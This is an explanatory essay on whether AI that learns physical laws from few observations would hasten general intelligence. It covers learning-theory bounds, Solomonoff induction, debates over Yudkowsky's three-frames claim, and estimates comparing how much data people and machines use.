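# Would AI that learns physical laws from little data bring general intelligence sooner?

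## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, without a person writing out the rules. Today's large models learn from far more text, images and recorded problem-solving than any person encounters in a lifetime. Some researchers see this as a sign of a deeper weakness. They think current systems learn patterns that hold in their training data, whereas people often work out how something operates and can then handle situations quite unlike those they have seen. They argue that a machine that could infer the rules of an unfamiliar system from a few observations would handle new situations much better, and that building one would bring general intelligence closer.

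Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Some writers define it by what the AI can already do and others by what it can learn to do, and much of the dispute depends on which definition a writer uses.

### The terms

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one new postman learns his round in two days and another needs two weeks, the first is more sample-efficient. But the comparison depends on which data are counted, since the faster postman may have grown up on those streets. Task data are only the observations or attempts made in the new task. Lifetime data are everything the learner has been trained on or experienced, before and during the task. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the interviewer Dwarkesh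 Patel puts the task data for a teenager learning to drive at about 20 hours of practice. The teenager's lifetime data also include some 16 years of seeing how things move.

Generalisation is performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A clerk who has learned to read handwriting from a thousand envelopes generalises in distribution when he reads the next envelope from the same town. A letter in eighteenth-century script is out of distribution because it differs in kind from what he practised on. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) divides the range more finely. Local generalisation is handling new points from a known source, given dense examples of it. Broad generalisation is handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have this ability.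 Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before.

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the same data, and a prior is that tendency expressed as probabilities. Someone who has seen the bus come at 8.10, 8.20 and 8.30 expects another at 8.40, although the same three arrivals also fit a timetable with no further bus until noon. Every learner needs such preferences, a point Chollet draws from the "No Free Lunch" theorem. The theorem states that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem, so a method does better than chance only by assuming something about the problems it will meet.

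A system law is a compact rule that determines how a system behaves across many conditions, such as Newton's law of gravitation or the rules of chess. A world model is a learner's internal account of how a system's state changes, which the learner can use to predict and plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a young driver who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery, and so can predict a skid. The driver has a world model without knowing a formula for friction, so a world model need not contain an explicit system law.

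Two further terms describe how language models learn. Pretraining is the first, large-scale training of a model on broad data, before it is given particular tasks. It is loosely like general schooling before a first job, though Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that he did not think pretraining had a human counterpart (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, interview, November 2025). In-context learning is learning from examples or feedback in a model's input, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model does not retain what it learned this way once the input is gone. A model that learns an invoice format from three samples in its input needs very little task data, but its lifetime data still include all of its pretraining data.

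### The argument in five steps

1. Machines need far more data than people to reach comparable performance.
2. They need so much because they fit patterns in the data instead of inferring the rules that produced the data.
3. A learner that inferred the rules would generalise further, including to cases out of distribution.
4. Weak generalisation is what holds back general intelligence.
5. A learner that infers rules from few observations would therefore shorten the path to general intelligence.

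The four steps are different kinds of claims. Step 1 is a measurement, and its result depends on whether one counts task data or lifetime data. Step 2 is a diagnosis, and the gap in data could have another explanation, such as useful assumptions that people inherit through evolution. Step 3 is a prediction about a kind of learner. Step 4 singles out one bottleneck among several candidates. Even if all four are true, the conclusion holds only if someone can build the new learner before existing methods would reach general intelligence without it, and this premise usually goes unstated.

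The researchers best known for making the argument emphasize different steps. Lake, Ullman and colleagues supply most of steps 2 and 3 in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016, published in a journal in 2017). They contrast pattern recognition, which treats prediction as the main purpose of learning, with model-building, in which a learner works out what causes what and uses that knowledge to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. Causal knowledge reduces the data needed for a new task because it carries over from earlier ones. A child who knows that solid objects persist when out of sight does not have to relearn this for each new game, because the physics is the same. Lake and colleagues do not present this as a case against neural networks. They expect future networks to have such knowledge built in or to learn it from earlier related tasks.

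Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he set out his proposal in 2022, also stresses steps 2 and 3, but he speaks of world models rather than rules. He wants machines to learn how the world changes, largely by watching, and then to plan with that knowledge. LeCun (2026) takes the same approach in his slides, where a world model predicts the results of imagined actions and the system searches for actions that accomplish its task. Such a model is closer to a simulator than to a list of equations. Meta AI explained in 2022 that it should drop detail that does not matter to the task, such as the position of each leaf on the trees beside a road. LeCun's case therefore supports a looser version of step 2, in which AI lacks an understanding of how events unfold, and not necessarily a compact law.

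Chollet mainly supports step 4, with a definition of intelligence centred on generalisation. Sutskever argues for steps 1 and 4. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He also believes that some principle of machine learning explains the human advantage, but he declined to describe it. That principle may not involve inferring rules, so his remarks aren't clear support for step 2.

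### Learning from little data and finding laws

The argument runs together two properties, sample efficiency and the ability to discover laws, and a learner can have either without the other.

Chollet gives a small example in which a learner succeeds on very little data without finding any law. Each point on a line is labeled true or false, and the learner sees two of them: −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if the number is greater than zero". That rule mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. This program contains no general statement about the line. The example shows that the shortest rule consistent with a few observations can be wrong, but one hand-picked case does not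 show that storing examples is better in general.

A system may also need little task data because someone else has already found the law. If an engineer writes Newton's law of gravitation into a program, the program can predict an orbit from a few observations, but it did not discover the law.

The opposite case is a learner that arrives at a rule after a great deal of observation. According to Meta AI, babies learn at around nine months that unsupported objects fall. Their rule is general enough to apply to cups and spoons they have never seen, but they reach it after most of a year of looking, dropping and grabbing.

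The assumptions that speed up everyday learning can even mislead a learner looking for a physical law. Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that people are born expecting objects to hold together, to persist and to affect one another only by contact. These expectations work very well for everyday objects, but Newton's law of gravitation violates the one about contact, because in it the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space.

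### Two definitions of general intelligence

Some definitions of general intelligence consider what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for this with batteries like those psychologists use on people, and report a score from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

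Chollet objects that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a good general ability to learn. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no such ability, and its methods carried over to little besides similar board games. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Even a lookup table, which matches each new situation to the nearest stored one, could master any video game given enough examples.

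He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. For one task, the core of his formula is:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet weights this by the probability of each course of training that brings the learner up to the required skill, then averages over all the tasks in the scope. He measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as shares of the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the share that the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience is the share that the training data supply, counting at each step only what is relevant and new to the learner. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing when one has both the starting state and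 the shortest program that handles every training case perfectly. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, each with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 0.5 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

This definition makes step 4, the claim that weak generalisation holds back general intelligence, close to true by definition. Step 4 is then harder to dispute but less informative, because a system could score badly on Chollet's measure and still do most office work if its developers had trained it on enough of that work. If general intelligence is instead defined by performance, step 4 is a factual claim that could be false.

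The formula also doesn't settle the other steps. It has no term for laws, so a learner that managed without them would score no lower. It also doesn't count all the data a model has seen in its lifetime. If we treat pretraining as part of a model's starting state, the formula counts only the part relevant to the task at hand, so a vast amount of irrelevant training data barely lowers the model's score.

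Chollet built his definition to guide research and to underpin a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, and does not present it as the only true definition of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, sort definitions by whether a system can do tasks "out of the box" or can learn to do them. They prefer definitions based on learning, partly because speed of adaptation can be measured, while a test of performance has to keep up with an endless list of tasks. They would drop the word "general", arguing that human abilities are themselves specialised. Sutskever similarly says that a person is not an AGI in the sense of already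 knowing every job, and he would rather aim for something like an eager fifteen-year-old who can learn any of them.

Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) can depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a performance-based definition but failed under one based on skill acquisition. He did the scoring alone. His sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems may be out of date, but newer models don't change the fact that the families of definition measure different things.

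### Three meanings of "shorten"

"Sooner" most plainly means that general intelligence arrives in an earlier year than it would have without the new learner. Whether the learner has that effect depends partly on the order of events. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the leading laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that plan works, the efficient learner will result from rapid progress that it did little to start.

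"Shorten" may also mean using less compute, that is, fewer calculations on fewer chips. A learner that needs little data might still use a lot of compute, because it might do many calculations on each observation. Sutskever recalled to Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Finding a new principle may therefore take fairly little compute. But he also allowed that human neurons may do more computation than researchers suppose, in which case a machine that learned as people do could need a lot of compute to run.

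The remaining meaning is a faster final transition, from the first machine that learns as well as a person to machines that surpass people across the economy. Patel described two ways this could happen quickly. The learner might become very good at machine-learning research and improve itself, or many copies might learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned, which human minds cannot do. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but he added that the world is large and its parts move at different speeds. Neither route requires the learner to come early. If it were found shortly before general intelligence would have arrived anyway, it would barely change that date but could still shorten the transition that follows.

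## Why would knowing the law reduce the data a learner needs?

According to step 3 of the argument, a learner that infers rules will generalise further. Learning theory, the mathematics of how much data a learner needs, supports part of this prediction. A learner uses data to rule out wrong answers, so it needs less data if it starts with fewer possible answers. For example, a doctor choosing between two diagnoses needs fewer tests than one choosing among two hundred.

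### Counting the candidate rules

The simplest result applies to a learner with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. The learner sees examples with their correct answers and picks any rule on the list that agrees with all of them. According to *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024), the following number of examples, m, is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

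Here H is the list of rules, |H| is the number of rules in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The chosen rule should get at most a fraction ε of new cases wrong. Random examples can mislead, so δ is the accepted chance that the chosen rule has an error rate above ε.

*Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) gives a short proof. A rule counts as bad if it gets more than a share ε of cases wrong. The chance that a given bad rule agrees with all m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad rule on the list agrees with all of them is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

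Suppose ε and δ are both 0.01. About a billion rules (2^30) can be written in 30 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is 20.8. Adding 4.6 for δ and multiplying by 100 gives about 2,500 examples. For rules that take a million bits, the same calculation gives about 69 million. A model with 62,500 parameters of 16 bits each takes a million bits, because *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) multiplies the number of parameters by the bits in each. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible rules but adds only about 69 examples, so the data needed grow linearly with the length of the rules.

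These figures are enough, but the learner may need fewer examples. If it could ask questions that each ruled out half of the remaining rules, 30 answers would identify one rule among a billion. It would need many more random examples, because a rule that is almost right makes a wrong prediction in only about one case in a hundred.

Real measurements contain errors, so often no rule on the list fits the data perfectly. The learner then picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) gives the number of examples it needs as (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ). With the same settings, the 30-bit list needs about 520,000 examples instead of 2,500.

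The formula also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), which credits the result to Blumer and colleagues (1987), states this condition as independent draws from one distribution. If someone learns to recognise edible mushrooms from 2,500 specimens in a Danish forest, the guarantee applies in that forest but not in Japan. The bound therefore supports the claim that fewer candidate rules mean less data, but only for new cases from the same distribution.

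### Paying for length

So far every rule on the list has counted equally. The minimum description length principle allows a very long list but penalizes each rule according to its length. *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (2022) describes the learner as picking the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in code and L(D|H) is the length of the additional code needed to recover the data D given the hypothesis.

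Suppose a table of timed drops takes 10 bits per drop. A formula for the distance takes 100 bits, but each drop then needs only 2 more bits to record the small measurement error. For three drops, the table takes 30 bits and the formula with its errors takes 106, so the learner should keep the table. The formula takes fewer bits only from the thirteenth drop, when the table takes 130 bits and the formula with its errors takes 126.

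Now suppose a second learner's language already has symbols for squared time and the strength of gravity, so the formula takes only 20 bits. Three drops are enough, because describing them with the formula takes 26 bits in total, compared with 30 for the table. This learner needs ten fewer observations than the first, entirely because of its language, which an engineer may have supplied or the learner may have built from earlier data. Programs that search for formulas in real measurements face the same trade-off between a formula's length and its fit.

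### Solomonoff induction

In the early 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff extended this preference for short descriptions to every possible computer program, treating each as a candidate explanation of a sequence of observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. The method drops every program whose output contradicts the observations so far. It then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

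The method's total error is finite even over an endless sequence. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability the method gives to the next bit being 0 and the true probability. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states that the expected sum of these errors is at most k ln √2 plus a constant, where k is the length in bits of a program for the true process. Since ln √2 is about 0.35, the limit is about 10 for a 30-bit program and about 347,000 for a million-bit program, plus the constant in each case. If the process involves no chance, the sum of the probabilities given to wrong answers is also at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 21 plus the constant for a 30-bit program.

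This guarantee, unlike the formula for a finite list, holds even if later observations don't resemble earlier ones. But it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. For example, a short program can print a million zeros and then only ones, so the method's total error on that sequence is small. Yet after the millionth zero, just as the pattern changes, the method will wrongly predict another zero with near certainty.

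The length k also has to cover everything the method observes, not only the rule of interest. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a program that generates realistic films would be enormous, so the usual bound is of little use. They prove a separate bound for the labels alone, which holds whatever the films contain. If the classifying program has k bits and runs within a fixed time limit, the total squared error grows no faster than k³(log k)⁴. This bound grows much faster with the length of the rule than 0.35k does, but it does not depend on the complexity of the films. A learner watching the world through a camera faces a similar problem, because generating the scene takes a long program even if the laws of motion are short.

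No computer can carry out the method in full. It would have to combine the predictions of infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next symbol, and no general procedure can identify all of those. A computer can approach the answer from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never tell how close it is. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) recommends a related method, minimum description length, which a computer can use if the prior is computable.

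The constant in the bounds raises another difficulty when data are scarce, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that describes any given string, however complicated, in one bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that natural programming languages have no such bias, and that a short program can translate between any two of them, so description lengths differ by at most the size of the translator. That difference hardly matters over millions of observations, but with only three it can decide which theory the learner prefers, as it did for the two learners with the timed drops.

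### Why some preference is unavoidable

Chollet used the "No Free Lunch" theorem to argue that every learner needs assumptions. In the version for classification, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible problems with two answers. For example, a learner might have to sort letters into junk and wanted mail. For each possible way of sorting them that makes the next letter junk, another agrees about all the letters so far but makes the next one wanted. A learner that gives both ways in each pair the same prior probability learns nothing about the next letter, however many it has opened.

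Nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern to learn. For a string of bits picked at random, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is at most about two in a million. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are very different, because they found that trained networks can compress the labels in most of the datasets they tried. Real problems tend to have short descriptions, so a learner that prefers short descriptions can do well on many of them.

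Goldblum and colleagues also found this preference in ordinary neural networks not designed to look for laws. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences that short expressions could generate, and untrained language models with random weights had the same bias. Networks built for images generalised on tables of advertising clicks and airline delays, which have no spatial structure. These results weaken the contrast in step 2 between fitting patterns and inferring rules. A network may be biased towards simple explanations without representing any law, and a model with many more parameters than data points may still learn a function with a short description. The earlier figure of 69 million examples assumes a learner that treats all million-bit rules alike, which real networks don't do.

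The theorem does not show that the preference must be for short laws, and some fields may have no short laws to find.

### A ball that falls too slowly

Suppose a learner times a ball dropped from rest and finds that it falls 4.9 cm in 0.1 seconds, 19.6 cm in 0.2 seconds and 44.1 cm in 0.3 seconds. The distances are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, which suggests the law s = gt²/2, where s is distance, t is time and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The law predicts that the ball would fall 19.6 m in 2 seconds, although the learner has measured no fall longer than 44.1 cm.

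The formula s = 4.9t² + c × t(t − 0.1)(t − 0.2)(t − 0.3) also fits the three measurements exactly for any value of c, because the added part is zero at all three times. With c = 1 it predicts 31.2 m at 2 seconds, and with c = −0.5 it predicts 13.8 m. The learner selects c = 0 because that gives the shorter formula.

The preference helps when the ball is dense. A ball with a terminal speed of 100 metres per second, the speed at which air resistance stops it from accelerating, falls about 19.5 m in 2 seconds. The law's prediction is wrong by about 12 cm, while a learner that copied its nearest stored observation would predict 0.44 m.

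A table-tennis ball has a terminal speed of about 9 metres per second. If its air resistance grows with the square of its speed, the distance it falls in time t is (v²/g) ln cosh(gt/v), where v is the terminal speed and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The two formulas compare as follows.

| Time | Law without air | Light ball in air | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.90 cm | 4.89 cm | 0.1 mm |
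| 0.2 s | 19.60 cm | 19.45 cm | 1.5 mm |
| 0.3 s | 44.10 cm | 43.34 cm | 7.6 mm |
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 12.4 m | 7.2 m |

At 0.3 seconds the ball is moving at almost 3 metres per second, so a timing error of 0.003 seconds would hide the difference of about 8 mm. A learner with an ordinary stopwatch would accept the law for both balls, and its prediction for the light ball at 2 seconds would be more than 50% too high. Even so, that prediction would be closer than the one from the learner that copies, which misses by about 12 m.

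Repeating the short drops would help only if the timing improved or averaging many drops removed the errors. In a single drop lasting a full second, the two formulas' predictions would differ by about 74 cm. A law that holds can predict far beyond the data it was learned from, but a few measurements from a narrow range cannot show where it stops holding. A learner that suspects air resistance can choose the longer drop, but it needs some reason to suspect it, whether from earlier experience or from a habit of testing its rules at the extremes.

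### Could three video frames reveal the laws of physics?

The best-known answer to how little data a perfect reasoner would need comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. In the story, stars brighten or dim one at a time, about one each second, sending Earth a message in bits. The first picture takes 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. People as gifted as Einstein are common in this world, and they have ten years to study each picture before the next one arrives. They test their theories by showing students only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the rest. They have to make major revisions to their physics after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

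Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his sensory data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might think Newtonian mechanics more likely. He argues from Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits. If a program for the laws of physics takes a few thousand bits, three frames seem to hold far more data than a learner needs to identify it.

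Yudkowsky notes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The main rebuttal, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, rests largely on these two qualifications. Once a learner has worked out that an apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty. A photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no information about the scene, however many pixels the camera has.

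Falling apples also provide little evidence of gravity as Newton described it. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. Even in empty space, that would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance because of an error in dividing by the mass, but this does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. On video the apples fall side by side and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against a force between masses unless one already knows about the Earth. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a force in the laboratory.

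Many other theories fit the frames equally well. As titotal points out, the ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began developing general relativity from the idea that gravity and acceleration look the same within a small region, so a clever reasoner might well think of the theory. But for the same reason, it could not tell from the frames whether a planet was there at all. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight bending by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, as it passed the Sun.

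Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that the frames also hold indirect evidence. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, so a mind with unlimited computing power could work out which simple laws allow them to exist. But titotal's rebuttal used pictures of an apple and grass that titotal then revealed to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's law of gravitation nor general relativity. The defenders answer that a full explanation of the graphics must include the world in which someone wrote the programs, and that the shortest account of that world may still contain our physics. This answer depends on searching through whole universes, the part of Solomonoff induction that no computer can carry out.

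Some of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote that the machine would have general relativity under consideration, while titotal argues against a stronger claim, that the machine would find Newtonian gravity very likely after three frames. The weaker claim is close to trivial, because Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame. Only the stronger claim would matter for a machine that has to act on what it knows, and titotal's objections to it are persuasive. A program that reproduces the frames must specify the camera, the light, the apple and the background as well as the law, and these details may take far more bits than the law does. Newton's account also adds a planet that no frame shows. A constant downward acceleration explains the same motion in fewer bits, and a few frames of an apple would not show that the acceleration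 weakens with height.

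## How much more data do machines use than people, and why?

Step 1 of the argument, that machines need far more data than people, rests on comparisons like the one in Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference. By his figures, the ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion and a million at about 200 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times a person's total.

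Patel gives no source for the 2,000 words, but a higher count makes little difference. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. That makes 105 million words by the age of four, a figure the page calls far too high. At that rate, a person would hear 473 million words by 18, and the ratio would fall by a little more than half.

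For driving, the ratio depends heavily on which data one counts. By mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles using the company's supervised driving system. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour and 16 waking hours a day.

| Data counted | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words up to adulthood | 200 million | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 |
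| Driving practice only (Waymo) | 20 hours | 6.7 million hours | 330,000 |
| All waking hours to age 16 (Waymo) | 93,000 hours | 6.7 million hours | 70 |
| All waking hours to age 16 (Tesla) | 93,000 hours | 330 million hours | 3,600 |

Patel says the firms have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life. Tesla's mileage fits that range, but Waymo's road mileage does not, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. These ratios are rough because the miles a fleet has driven are not the same as the miles its software learned from.

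Evolution might explain why people learn to drive quickly, since animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever, who told Patel that models generalise much worse than people, points to mathematics and coding, which are too recent for that explanation. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*, a report on the interview, he thinks people still learn these skills more reliably and from less data than models do, and he credits people with "better machine learning, period".

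He offers no measurements for this claim, and his explanation relies partly on evolution. He thinks people have a better value function than machines, meaning a better sense of whether an intermediate step is good or bad, and that evolution fixed how emotions shape it. He gives the example of a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then needed hours to choose his socks. Evolution may have made people good at learning algebra, even though it cannot have given them knowledge of the subject.

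In a June 2026 essay, Samuel Knoche makes the fullest argument that these ratios are misleading. He argues that most of the gap exists because people start with better priors, have much larger networks, and practise in imagination, which language models are not yet trained to do. On this view, a teenager with 30 hours of driving lessons is like a model that has already had nearly two decades of pretraining.

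### What people start with

If evolution served as pretraining, it would be unfair to compare a person's lifetime data with those of a network that starts from random weights. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold trained weights. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the leading models take up terabytes. His figure allows a byte for each letter of DNA, but two bits are enough to distinguish four letters, and *AI Learning Efficiency* gives the genome's raw content as about 700 megabytes. Even a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, needs about 12 gigabytes of memory for its parameters. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and anything it holds about language must suit every language, because a child can learn whichever one its family speaks.

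This is a good argument against inherited weights, but inherited assumptions take up far less space and can still reduce the number of observations needed, as they did for the learner with the timed drops. Patel similarly thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which measure the error that learning tries to reduce.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They asked people to play a simple platform game, then redrew it to hide particular cues. In one version, plain blocks replaced recognisable things such as ladders and monsters. Other versions added decoy objects, disguised the surfaces a player could use, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull sideways.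 Hiding one kind of cue often slowed players down considerably. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects together, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.

A curiosity-driven learning program playing a smaller, related game did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never used them. So part of people's speed in a new game comes from knowledge that an untrained network lacks. The experiment cannot separate what the players inherited from what they learned in childhood. The tenfold slowdown also doesn't measure the full effect of prior knowledge, since even in the hardest version players still expected objects to persist and knew how to find their way around a space.

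Patel's second reply does not depend on the genome. A pretrained model also starts with broad knowledge, yet it still needs a lot of data for each new skill. Patel says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

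The kind of feedback that models receive explains some of this. Much of the practice is reinforcement learning, in which training makes successful attempts more likely. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts it with pretraining, where the model can learn something from every token. If a checker reports only whether the final answer is right, an attempt yields at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote pages of working. A teacher who points to the faulty line gives a student much more information. A model may therefore need more attempts than a student even if it learns as much from each bit of feedback.

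Models can learn some other things in context from only a few examples. In an earlier essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche notes that these include a new notation, a writing style and the conventions of a codebase, which models often learn about as efficiently as a person would. Patel's examples are skills that models have to learn through training, which changes their weights, and those still take models far more task data than people need.

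### What the senses add

The count of 200 million words leaves out everything else a child sees, hears and touches. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 300 terabytes by the age of 12. The largest text collections that developers of open models have reported contain about 40 trillion tokens, which take up about 80 terabytes. By this measure, a 12-year-old has received more data than a model trained on one of those collections.

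Patel counts sensory data differently and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, so models would still receive 100 to 10,000 times as much. The two estimates differ so much partly because visual data are so repetitive. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them.

Patel mainly replies that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The essayist Gwern Branwen similarly says in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns and what this implies for AI, believes that vision supplies over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. If so, a child blind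 from birth receives at most about 3 of Knoche's 300 terabytes, less than a twentieth of the text collection.

This is strong evidence that human intelligence does not depend on the volume of visual data. It is weaker evidence that intelligence does not depend on the senses in general, because a blind child can still learn by touch and movement that objects are solid and stay where one leaves them. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but signed conversation is language too, so their total may be higher than he suggests.

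Children also choose some of their data. They can pick things up, drop them and ask questions, while a model in pretraining learns from whatever text its developers provide. Branwen notes that, in theory, this difference could account for the entire gap, since well-chosen questions rule out wrong answers much faster than random examples do. But he doubts that it does in practice, because the data children choose do not look especially informative.

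### What size can buy

Larger models need less data to reach the same level of performance, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. One can estimate what this difference is worth from the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to their training runs in 2022:

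L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when a slightly larger model trained on slightly less data would do no better. This happens when

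a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is then b/a times the data term, so together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. In an infinitely large model the size term is zero. To reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, that model needs

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

which gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

DeepMind's published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, imply that an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published constants. Their estimates, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give a factor of about 7. Patel uses the same reasoning and says roughly 10.

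A model that needed 10 trillion tokens would therefore still need more than a trillion at infinite size, about 6,000 times the number of words a person encounters. Making it 20 times larger, as in Patel's comparison with the brain, would save less data because the size term would shrink but not disappear. The model would then need a little under a quarter as much data as before.

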